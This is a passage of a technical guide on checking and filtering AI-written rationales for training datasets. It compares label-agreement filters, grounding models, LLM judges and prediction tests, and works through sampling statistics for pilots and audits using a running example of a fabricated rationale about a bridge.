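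The filters that require the least compute don't use a language model. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set. Its method, LonsRex, builds training data for models that classify social-media claims as real or fake and explain why. LonsRex discards outputs that lack a verdict in the required format, exceed 4,096 tokens, contain unrecognisable characters or repeat themselves.

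CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a software library for building training data, adds a minimum length and several tests for duplicates, from identical text to text with nearly the same meaning. It also saves every rejected item with the reason. Users could check this record to see, for example, whether a length rule was mostly removing items with long passages.

The repainting story passes all these rules. A duplicate test that compares only the rationales could even remove sound ones and keep fabrications like this story, because thousands of items in the claims dataset should have much the same rationale, "The passage gives no cause", while invented causes vary from item to item. Comparing the passage, claim and rationale together avoids this.

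### Label agreement

A label-agreement filter checks only the verdict, not the reasoning before it. It passes both the sound rationale about the bridge and the repainting story because both end at "not supported", so a stricter threshold could not separate them.

The filter can still remove a lot of data. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think wrote the explanations without seeing the labels, and the filter dropped 14,258 of 35,554 items, or 40%. The same kind of filter dropped 6.3% in HuDEx. Many of the items dropped in *FaithLens* were presumably DeepSeek's mistakes, but some may have had wrong labels.

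Recorded answers are often wrong even in well-known tests. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and judged 16 reference answers incorrect or physically defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six benchmarks its experts audited, including many cases where the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was not. A label-agreement filter discards the sound rationale in such cases. In the claims dataset, it would discard the 736 label-blind rationales that reach the true label of a mislabelled item.

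### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

The 51.8% figure quoted earlier for olympiad mathematics comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected solutions from twelve open models and had mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise mark the first wrong step in each. They used up to five annotators per solution and discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set. This share rose with difficulty for every model.

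Newer models do better on hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 of the physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the result.

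Only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. One correctly stated that a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. These two solutions are probably the most worrying if a student model only has to answer correctly, but all 24 matter if people will read its explanations, because each contains a false statement.

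Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, count a different fault, in which a model reaches the answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Such a solution may contain only true, supported statements and still fail to explain the answer.

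The rates below measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

| Source | Task | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | A wrong or unjustified step | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Same | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH) | Same | 32.2%, 51.8% |
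| Yeadon and colleagues | Very hard physics | A false step | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | Hard mathematics and science | A shortcut in place of a derivation | 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model |

Software can catch some of these flaws. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes an automatic arithmetic check that flagged between 0.6% and 14.3% of five models' correct answers. A response that misstates a rule but still calculates the right answer passes every such check.

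Claims about texts rarely contain arithmetic to check, so the evaluation has to look at the argument separately. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), on scientific fact-checking, first checks whether a model reaches the expert's verdict, then whether it uses the same reasoning. If the reasoning differs, it checks whether the model's reasoning is grounded in the cited study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. The claims dataset needs this last test because a rationale can be sound even if it differs from the one an expert would write.

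### Grounding models

A grounding model takes a source and a statement and estimates whether the source supports the statement. Many of these models grew out of research on entailment, the relation recorded in e-SNLI. To filter rationales, software can split each one into single statements, as the human readers did, and reject it if any statement scores below a threshold. In the bridge item, the source is "The bridge closed for repairs in 2014", so "The bridge closed for repainting" and "The bridge stayed open throughout 2014" should both score low.

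This works less well when a sound rationale uses statements that aren't in the passage. The model may reject "Bridges need repairs for many reasons besides floods" because the passage doesn't mention it, even though it is permitted background knowledge. A model trained on statements about events may also reject "The passage gives no cause for the repairs" because it describes an absence. Most false alarms would then be on "not supported" items. The project can reduce them by adding permitted background facts to the source and by checking statements about absence with a separate question, such as "Does the passage give a cause?"

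Small models also make mistakes of their own. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorizes the errors of a verifier with 1 billion parameters. It accepted claims that shared words with the document but weren't supported by it, failed to combine facts from several sentences, and confused negations and times. It also rejected claims because one part lacked explicit evidence, and it justified some verdicts with reasons that weren't in the document.

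Si and colleagues compared specialised models with general ones on 12 datasets, each pairing documents with claims. They used a cleaned version of the data because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. The table gives some of the average F1 scores, which weight the two classes equally, and the cost of about 1,200 checks where they reported it.

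| Model | Kind | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Specialised, 355 million parameters | 75.6 | – |
| MiniCheck | Specialised, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | – |
| FaithLens | Specialised, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | General | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 86.1 | $15.30 |

An F1 of 86 corresponds to roughly one wrong verdict in seven if the classes are equally common and the errors are split evenly between them. The general models in the table are at least about a year old, so current ones may score higher. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 93.5 on one dataset but 72.7 on one-sentence news summaries.

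If each of the 40,000 rationales contains three statements, a full pass takes 120,000 checks. At the costs above, that would be about $10 with FaithLens and $1,530 with GPT-5.2. Splitting claims into smaller facts barely changed the scores in these tests (FaithLens went from 86.4 to 86.6), but the claims were already short. A rationale usually has several statements, and checking them one at a time shows which are faulty.

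### LLM judges

An LLM judge can check for any fault that its prompt describes, including invalid steps. The judge in CuratorKIT lists supported and unsupported claims and gives a grounding score from 0 to 1. By default, the library rejects anything below 0.7. The library shows the judge the exact source text that the teacher used. A pipeline that searches for the source again may find a similar passage instead of the original, and so reject a sound rationale or accept a faulty one.

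A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty rationales it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound ones it passes. Yeadon and colleagues measured both for eight models that read the physics solutions without a reference answer. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% |
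| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity only because it flagged nearly everything. Finding the exact error was harder than detecting that a solution was faulty, and on average the eight judges correctly identified the first wrong step in 26% of faulty solutions.

A model can be a poor judge even on easier material. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests several models on grade-school problems from *ProcessBench*. When Qwen2.5-32B checked whole solutions, it accepted 98.5% of the correct ones but handled only 45.9% of the faulty ones correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.3% on correct solutions and 80.7% on faulty ones. The paper's method, which tries to trace an error back to its origin, raised DeepSeek's accuracy on correct solutions to 95.3% without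 lowering its accuracy on faulty ones.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic grades for proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad before and after human review, and finds automatic grading accurate. This is weaker evidence than two independent gradings would be, because reviewers who start from a model's grade may be inclined to keep it.

#### Showing the judge the answer

In the physics study, giving a judge the correct label raised sensitivity by about 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong final answers, because the judge only had to compare two answers. There was no sign of a benefit on the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step. Average sensitivity on those fell from about 52% to 44%, though the fall could be chance.

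Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven judges that each answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without being given an answer. The judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

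The judges also invented faults, so a judge can evidently rationalise a verdict much as a teacher rationalises a label. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong "correct" answer, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

A judge that sees a wrong label beside a rationale justifying it is in the same position as the judges in the first experiment. A judge that sees the recorded labels would therefore be less likely to catch the 800 wrong ones in the claims dataset. It is safer for the judge to check support from the passage alone and for software to compare the labels separately.

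#### Leniency towards a judge's own family

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model is lenient towards its own output and recommend a separate, typically stronger judge. The studies described here provide weaker evidence of this leniency than the advice suggests. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate explanations from many models, including its own, and repeated the ratings with GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1's readability score fell from 99.8 to 95.3 when GPT-5-mini was the judge, which the researchers interpret as a sign of self-preference. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 5.0 points and o3's by 4.4, so GPT-5-mini may be a stricter judge overall.

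Ren and colleagues compared the verdicts of panels of model judges with those of doctoral-level experts on 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 77.7% of the time when models could judge their own solutions and 75.4% when they couldn't. A single Gemini judge agreed with them 71.6% of the time. Models may still be lenient toward their own solutions in other settings, but a stronger argument for a separate judge is that copies of one model share factual errors. If the teacher wrongly states that the bridge closed for repainting, the same model acting as judge may make the same error.

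#### Scores compared with human ratings

Some judges score overall quality. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested four such scores on 1,560 explanations for items from sentence-pair inference, fact-checking and summary verification. Three crowdworkers rated how well each explanation justified the correct label. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

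| Score | Underlying model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.484 |
| Themis | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.387 |
| TigerScore | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | −0.219 |
| Auto-J | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.123 |

TigerScore counts errors, so a negative correlation is expected. These are old models, but even the best score agreed only moderately with people. The model that produced it was trained on human judgements of explanations for the kind of sentence pairs used in e-SNLI, so it is specialized for part of this test.

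A fixed cut-off on such a score can remove some kinds of items more than others. Yang and colleagues dropped training explanations that scored below 0.3 on a smaller version of the Acceptability model. The average score was 0.671 for e-SNLI, whose entries average 38 words, and 0.394 for e-FEVER, whose entries average 118. Length may not fully explain the difference, because GPT-3 wrote the e-FEVER explanations. Even so, a project should check whether its cut-off mostly removes items with long passages.

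### Testing whether a rationale predicts the label

A prediction test gives a model the rationale and measures whether the label becomes more likely. It needs no human ratings and no separate source of facts. LonsRex applies the idea to single steps, using the formula

$$\Delta_l=\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x,E)-\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x,E_{\setminus l})$$

where x is the claim, E is the full rationale, E∖l is the rationale with step l removed, and ŷ is the teacher's verdict. P is the probability that a smaller model θ gives to that verdict. A positive Δ means that the step makes the verdict more likely, and a negative Δ means that it counts against the verdict.

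Wang and colleagues started with 316,652 claims labelled real or fake. Three Qwen3 models each wrote a rationale and a verdict for every claim, about 948,000 in all. Filtering by label agreement and the basic rules left about 598,000 rationales. In a preliminary analysis of rationales with correct verdicts, 42.85% of the steps on average had a negative Δ, and most steps had a Δ near zero.

The researchers conclude that label agreement leaves many useless steps in the data. That is probably right, but the figure for rationales with wrong verdicts was almost the same, at 41.55%. Δ measures how much a step helps the rationale's verdict, whether or not that verdict is true, so a low share of negative steps is not evidence that an argument is correct.

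They also looked for the smallest number of steps that could support the verdict on their own. Two steps were enough in 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer in 12.9%. The published test requires the chosen steps to reach 99% of the full rationale's log-probability. Because log-probabilities are negative, this means the chosen steps must score slightly higher than the full rationale, which may partly explain the low figures.

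To select rationales, LonsRex averages two scores. The first is

$$\phi_s=s_{\text{nec}}\,(1-s_{\text{suf}})$$

s_nec is the average Δ multiplied by the share of steps that don't count against the verdict, with a negative average set to zero. s_suf is the log-probability of the verdict given only the three most helpful steps, minus its log-probability given all of them. The score is higher for rationales in which most steps contribute and a few steps alone don't support the verdict as well as the full set.

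The second score compares the rationales written for the same claim. It groups similar steps into "perspectives", such as checking the reliability of the source, and scores perspective m as

$$\phi_m=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\,:\,m\in E_k}\log\sigma(\Delta_{km})$$

where K is the number of rationales for the claim, the sum covers those that contain the perspective, Δ is the effect of removing it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rationale's score is the sum over its perspectives. The aim is to reward rationales that cover more of the useful ones. As published, however, every term is negative, so adding a perspective always lowers the sum.

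LonsRex kept 200,000 of the 598,000 rationales. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on them averaged 83.1% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for one trained on all 598,000, so the selection helped prediction.

#### Useful and false

A false statement can be useful for prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives "not supported" a probability of 0.60 given only the bridge passage and the claim. Adding the true statement "The passage gives no cause for the repairs" raises this to 0.85, while adding the false statement "The bridge closed for repainting" instead raises it to 0.95. If each statement is the only step in its rationale, the true one has a Δ of log(0.85/0.60) = 0.35 and the false one has a Δ of log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46, so a filter that ranks by Δ places the false one higher.

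An empty restatement such as "The passage does not support the claim" can also score well, because it reveals the label. But if two sound steps make the same point, removing either one changes little, so both can look useless.

LonsRex has no step that checks stated facts. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, one of the three teachers, rate the students' rationales for readability, agreement with the true label, and whether they added knowledge beyond the claim, which an invented detail can appear to do.

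#### The three filters in FaithLens

Si and colleagues apply a prediction test to the whole explanation. Their teacher writes a chain of thought and then a separate explanation for readers. After the label-agreement filter, they keep an explanation only if

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid d,c,t,e)<\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid d,c,t)$$

where y is the recorded label, d the document, c the claim, t the chain of thought and e the explanation. PPL is perplexity, which falls as the model becomes more confident of the label. The explanation has to add confidence beyond what the chain of thought already gives.

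The third filter is meant to preserve diversity, because the first two may leave too many easy items. It sorts the data into 10 clusters and takes the most central item of each. It then places a candidate in the prompt as a worked example and keeps the candidate if perplexity falls for at least five of the 10 central items. The filters that need more compute run later, so they have fewer items to process.

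The complete system scored 86.4 for detecting unsupported claims and 90.4 for its explanations. The table shows how many items each filter removed and the system's scores without that filter.

| Filter left out | Items it had removed | Detection score without it | Explanation score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 14,258 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Perplexity | 4,363 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Diversity | 5,004 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
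| All three | 23,625 | 81.2 | 82.3 |

The perplexity filter made the most difference to the explanations and the least to detection. Leaving out the diversity filter also raised the standard deviation of results across the 12 datasets from 4.6 to 6.4. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only on items that the model had classified correctly. This score doesn't measure unsupported content. The repainting story could also pass all three filters.

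After fine-tuning, Si and colleagues trained the model further with a reward for explanations that lead an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct label. When they replaced that small model with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the explanation score fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong model can find the correct label even when the explanation is wrong. A prediction test therefore needs a model weak enough to depend on the rationale, but such a model may also be more easily swayed by a fabricated one.

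### Correcting a judge's count

The share of rationales that a judge flags isn't the defect rate, because the judge misses some faults and raises false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 8% of the 40,000 rationales, and tests on known examples give it a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%. (All figures for this dataset are illustrative.) The correction used for human readers and planted faults applies here too. With a for the share flagged, d for the true defect rate, Se for sensitivity, and one minus the specificity Sp as the false-alarm rate, it gives

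$$d=\frac{a-(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}-(1-\mathrm{Sp})}=\frac{0.08-0.04}{0.75-0.04}\approx 0.056$$

A defect rate of 5.6% means about 2,254 faulty rationales, which divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1,690 | 563 | 2,254 |
| Sound | 1,510 | 36,237 | 37,746 |
| Total | 3,200 | 36,800 | 40,000 |

(Rounding accounts for the difference of one in the first row.) Dropping every flagged rationale lowers the defect rate from 5.6% to 1.5%, leaving 563 faulty rationales among 36,800. It also discards 1,510 sound ones, nearly half of those the judge flagged. If these mostly mention background knowledge or missing information, the remaining data will contain too few rationales of the kind that "not supported" items need.

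The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the 96% specificity was measured on 200 sound rationales, its 95% interval runs from about 93.3% to 98.7%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 75%, the defect rate could then be from 1.9% to 9.1%. At a specificity of 92%, the judge would flag 8% of a dataset with no faults.

Both rates have to be measured on rationales like those in the dataset. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the judges flagged 32.4% of the 300 expert-labelled solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, but the judges caught only 61% of the solutions that the experts flagged. By these figures, about a third of the judges' flags were false alarms, which amounts to about 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. For the model with the lowest rate of shortcuts, the judges flagged only 8.2% of correct answers. Putting that 8.2% into the formula with the 61% and 17% rates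 gives a negative defect rate, which is impossible. The 300 solutions came from hard problems, and the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious ones, so the false-alarm rate measured on them doesn't apply to that model's correct answers in general.

Adding a second judge can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. With two independent judges at the rates assumed above, dropping a rationale if either judge flags it would leave 141 faulty rationales in the data and discard 2,959 sound ones. Dropping it only if both flag it would leave 986 faulty rationales and discard 60 sound ones. Real judges tend to miss the same faults, so the gain would be smaller. With a single judge, people who have time to review the 3,200 flagged rationales can restore the 1,510 sound ones, but the 563 faulty ones that the judge missed stay in the data.

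Some pipelines rewrite flagged items instead of dropping them. CuratorKIT can regenerate an answer that fails its grounding check, changing the temperature or the prompt, and keeps the first version that passes. This repairs some real faults but also gives a persistent fabrication more chances to pass the check. If the teacher keeps inventing a cause for the bridge closure, and each new version has an independent 25% chance of passing, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five will pass.

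## From a pilot to the full run

If a prompt has a flaw, running it on 40,000 items can reproduce that flaw thousands of times. A pilot is a cheap way to find such flaws first. For the claims dataset, the work could go through the stages below. (All batch sizes and results for this dataset are illustrative.)

| Stage | What happens | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The teacher writes rationales for 50 items. People read them and revise the prompt. | Is the prompt ready to test? |
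| Set limits | The project writes down the highest defect rate it will accept. | What will count as failure? |
| Pilot | With the prompt fixed, the teacher writes rationales for 100 new items, and people read them all. | Start the full run, or go back to drafting? |
| Full run | The teacher covers all 40,000 items, and software logs every failed output. | Which groups of items need another attempt? |
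| Filter | Automatic filters check every rationale. | Which rationales stay? |
| Audit | People read 300 rationales chosen at random from those that remain. | Release the data, repair it or discard it? |

Readers check each rationale statement by statement, and faults planted in the rationales show how many they miss. The drafting batch can't be used to estimate the defect rate, because people revised the prompt until that batch looked good.

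### Setting the limit beforehand

The project has to set the limit on defects before anyone sees the result, because people who have seen a result can easily find reasons to accept it. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The project chooses a defect rate it would be happy with, a rate it would refuse, and the risks it can tolerate of rejecting good data and of accepting bad data. These choices determine how many items to read and c, the largest number of defects with which the data still passes.

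Suppose the project would be happy with 1% and would refuse 5%, and that its readers catch 70% of faults. Readers then find a fault in a share 0.7d of the rationales, where d is the true defect rate. The chance that 300 rationales pass is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{300}{k}(0.7d)^k(1-0.7d)^{300-k}$$

With the limit c set to 5, data with a 1% defect rate passes 98% of the time, data with a 2% rate passes about 75% of the time, and data with a 5% rate passes 4.8% of the time. Ignoring the faults that readers miss would raise the limit to 8, and data with a 5% defect rate would then pass 27% of the time.

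The pilot can use the same limit of five faults, but in 100 items. A prompt with a 15% defect rate would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would pass 86% of the time. The pilot can therefore catch a prompt with a very high defect rate, but only the audit can show that the data is good enough.

### Two published pipelines

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining the decisions of text classifiers. To tune it, the researchers needed rationales in the form of highlights rather than free text. People had already highlighted HateXplain, a collection of toxic posts, but the researchers had no highlights for the training portions of SST-2 (sentiment) or CoLA (grammatical acceptability).

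The researchers first had four models highlight HateXplain posts under several prompts, because they could check the results against human highlights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest. They then prepared 30 human-annotated examples for each of the other datasets, wrote seven versions of the prompt and kept the one that scored best on validation data. With that prompt, the F1 against human highlights was 0.88 on CoLA but only 0.66 on SST-2, where people had not highlighted 42% of the words that the model did. After a label-agreement filter and "light spot-checking", the full run left 2,426 training sentences from CoLA and 5,971 from SST-2.

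Calibrating on human data is a strength. But Mihaila and colleagues used the same validation data to choose the prompt and to score it, so the score is probably a little too high, and they didn't then test the prompt on fresh data. They also don't report how many highlights they spot-checked or how many they removed.

In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a passage and to explain its verdict. GPT-5 wrote the training rationales without seeing the labels. The researchers first inspected candidate prompts and rejected those that often led to invalid formats, generic explanations or claims with little basis in the passage. Qwen3-Max then judged rationales from the four remaining prompts.

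| Prompt | Specificity (of 5) | Grounding (of 5) | Coherence (of 5) | Teacher's accuracy | Overall (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4.18 | 4.88 | 4.83 | 72% | 4.38 |
| Concise | 4.10 | 4.58 | 4.62 | 65% | 4.18 |
| Rubric-based | 4.39 | 4.96 | 4.68 | 63% | 4.20 |
| One-shot | 4.46 | 4.83 | 4.65 | 66% | 4.18 |

The balanced prompt won because the overall score includes accuracy. On the three quality scores alone, it averages 4.63, compared with 4.68 for the rubric-based prompt. A label-agreement filter later drops every wrong verdict, so higher accuracy mainly means fewer calls whose output is discarded. Someone worried about unsupported content might well have chosen the rubric-based prompt, which scored highest for grounding, although the differences are small and come from a single judge.

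Su and colleagues report what their filter removed, which few projects do. It kept 71.88% of GPT-5's outputs and dropped 27.82% for a wrong verdict and 0.30% for a broken format. This left 19,684 rationales, which implies about 27,400 calls to GPT-5. The figures also give a rough estimate of how many kept rationales rest on lucky guesses. If GPT-5 was guessing whenever it got the verdict wrong, it would have guessed right about as often, and 39% of the kept rationales would rest on a guess. A teacher model can also be confidently wrong, so the true share may be much lower.

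Two of their printed examples show how little the filter depends on the argument. Both rationales attributed a review to a person, for much the same reasons. The first cited a restaurant review's informal, slightly unpolished phrasing, and the filter dropped it because an AI had written the review. The second relied partly on a hotel review's colloquial interjections and small typos, and the filter kept it because a person had written that review.

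The trained student also makes things up. It correctly attributes a short cat-food review to an AI, but one of its reasons is that the review praises taste while emphasising convenience, and the review mentions neither. The researchers ran two tests on the student's rationales. Every rationale agreed with the student's verdict, and another model could predict the verdict from the rationale 99.8% of the time, even with the label words removed. An invented reason can pass both tests. Checking a sample of rationales from the teacher, GPT-5, statement by statement could show whether the student learned to invent reasons from it.

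### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people read n rationales chosen at random and find no faults. If the true defect rate is d, the chance of this is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a lucky sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-d)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-d)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.00$$

When d is small, ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so

$$d\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

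If readers find no faults in a sample of 100 rationales, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 3% by the shortcut 3/n and 2.95% by the exact formula. At 2.95%, a full run of 40,000 could contain up to about 1,180 faulty rationales. If readers catch only a share s of the faults, the chance that they find none in a sample of n is (1 − sd)ⁿ, where d is the true fault rate, and the upper bound rises to about 3/(sn).

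| Clean sample | Upper bound on the defect rate | Faulty items in 40,000 | The same if readers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,330 | 3,320 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1,180 | 1,690 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 400 | 570 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 240 | 340 |

When the sample contains k faults, an exact interval extends the same reasoning to both ends. Its limits are the rates d₁ and d₂ at which

$$P(X\ge k\mid d_1)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le k\mid d_2)=0.025$$

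where X is the number of faults in a random sample of the same size. Klie and colleagues recommend this interval and warn against the formula in many textbooks, which works badly for rare faults.

Suppose readers find faults in 3 of the 100 pilot items. The textbook formula gives an interval of −0.3% to 6.3% for the defect rate, which includes impossible negative values. The exact interval is 0.6% to 8.5%, or roughly 250 to 3,400 faulty items in the full dataset. Three faulty items is within the limit of five, so the full run goes ahead, but the defect rate is still very uncertain.

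Most published error rates come without a confidence interval. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveys 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. Where researchers had checked a subset, its median size was 200, and none justified their choice of size. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items and reporting a confidence interval.

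The survey's main cautionary example is TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later checked every item and found 23.9%. The survey treats this as a lesson about sample size. But the exact confidence interval for 20 faults in 300 is about 4% to 10%, so an unlucky sample is a poor explanation for the gap. The creators more likely missed errors or applied a looser standard, in which case checking more items the same way would not have corrected the estimate.

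### The HuDEx sample

HuDEx describes a careful sampling design but doesn't report its outcome. Of the outputs from Llama3 70B, 95.3% had the expected format, and 98.3% of those matched the recorded label, which gives the 93.7% agreement mentioned earlier. That is surprisingly high, given that the same model's accuracy was 71.8%, 82.7% and 47.9% when it later classified test items from the same sources. The most likely explanation is that the prompt for writing explanations included the label, in which case the 93.7% mostly reflects how well the model followed instructions.

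To check the explanations themselves, the researchers planned a human evaluation with a confidence level of 99%, an assumed defect rate of 50% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The standard formula turns these into a sample size:

$$n_0=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{2.576^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.02^2}\approx4{,}150$$

Here z is the value for 99% confidence, p the assumed defect rate and e the margin. A finite dataset needs slightly fewer. The training items add up to 36,357, so about N = 34,070 explanations passed the label-agreement filter, and the correction gives

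$$n=\frac{n_0}{1+(n_0-1)/N}\approx3{,}700$$

The researchers write that people evaluated the sample and that this validated the explanations. They don't report how many explanations people read or how many of those were faulty.

The formula can't fill that gap, because someone chooses all its inputs before reading any explanations. The 50% is a cautious assumption, not an estimate of how many explanations are bad. Because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, the sample will be big enough whatever the true rate is. Two teams could describe their sampling in identical words even if one found 37 faults in 3,700 explanations, a defect rate of 1%, and the other found 1,110, a rate of 30%.

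One indirect sign suggests the rate wasn't zero. GPT-4o rated the factuality of Llama3 70B's explanations of test items, and the averages ranged from 1.93 to 2.59 out of 3. But Llama3 wrote those explanations with a different prompt and often reached the wrong verdict, so the scores can't replace a count of faults in the training data.

### How a good pilot misleads

Trying several prompts makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Suppose seven prompts all have a true defect rate of 5% and people read 50 rationales from each. If the results are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one prompt will show no defects in its sample. The remedy is to test the chosen prompt on new items. If those results lead to another revision, the revised prompt needs another new batch, because the previous one was used to revise it.

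An easy sample also makes the prompt look better than it is. *KEA Explain* (2025) describes a system that explains hallucinations in summaries. Its human check used 20 summaries that people had rated as clearly inconsistent with their articles. Even among these, the explanations got worse as the hallucinations became less blatant, so subtler cases would probably have lowered the explanations' ratings further. A sample that is too hard can make the error rate look too high. For TACRED, one group of researchers estimated an error rate of around 50% from a smaller, biased sample, about twice what the full check found. Klie and colleagues likewise object to estimating a defect rate from items that an automatic error detector has picked out. Such items are good for finding faults, but only a random sample can show how common the faults are.

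The pilot has to draw from every source in the full dataset, because a narrow sample can miss a problem altogether. Mihaila and colleagues compared their method with LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the text. LLiMe produced a valid explanation for every SST-2 item, but failed on 4% of the CoLA items and 86% of the HateXplain items, probably because safety filters blocked the toxic text. A pilot on SST-2 alone would have missed this problem.

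Even a random pilot says little about rare groups. In the claims dataset, the teacher wrote 3,136 of the rationales, or 7.8%, with the label visible. A random 100 would include about eight of them. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a set number from each group and weighting the results by the groups' true sizes:

$$\hat d=\sum_j w_j\,\hat d_j$$

where w is a group's share of the dataset and d̂ with the subscript j is the defect rate found in that group. Suppose people read 100 label-visible rationales and find 12 faults, then read 200 of the others and find 2. The weighted rate is 0.078 × 12% + 0.922 × 1%, or about 1.9%. Simply dividing 14 faults by 300 items would give 4.7%. The stratified sample also reveals that about half of all the faults are in that 7.8% of the data, so the project knows which prompt to fix.

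But reading extra items from small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this by estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large multiple-choice test from 200 checked answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when checks were in proportion to group size. Proportional sampling is therefore better for estimating the overall rate, and extra items from a small group are worth reading only if the project needs that group's rate.

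Repeated faults are another trap. A teacher may reuse one bad sentence in hundreds of similar items, as the CoS-E annotator did with the line about rivers and valleys. This does no harm to an estimate from a simple random sample. But pilots often take the first 100 items in a file, and those may come from a handful of templates. If the batch has m items per template, and ρ is the correlation between faults in items from the same template, then n items are worth only

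$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five templates of 20 items and a correlation of 0.2, a batch of 100 is worth about 21, and finding no faults in it only puts the defect rate below about 13%. The project should sample across templates and, after finding a fault, search the whole dataset for the same wording. Once it has removed the copies, it needs a new random sample to estimate the defect rate.

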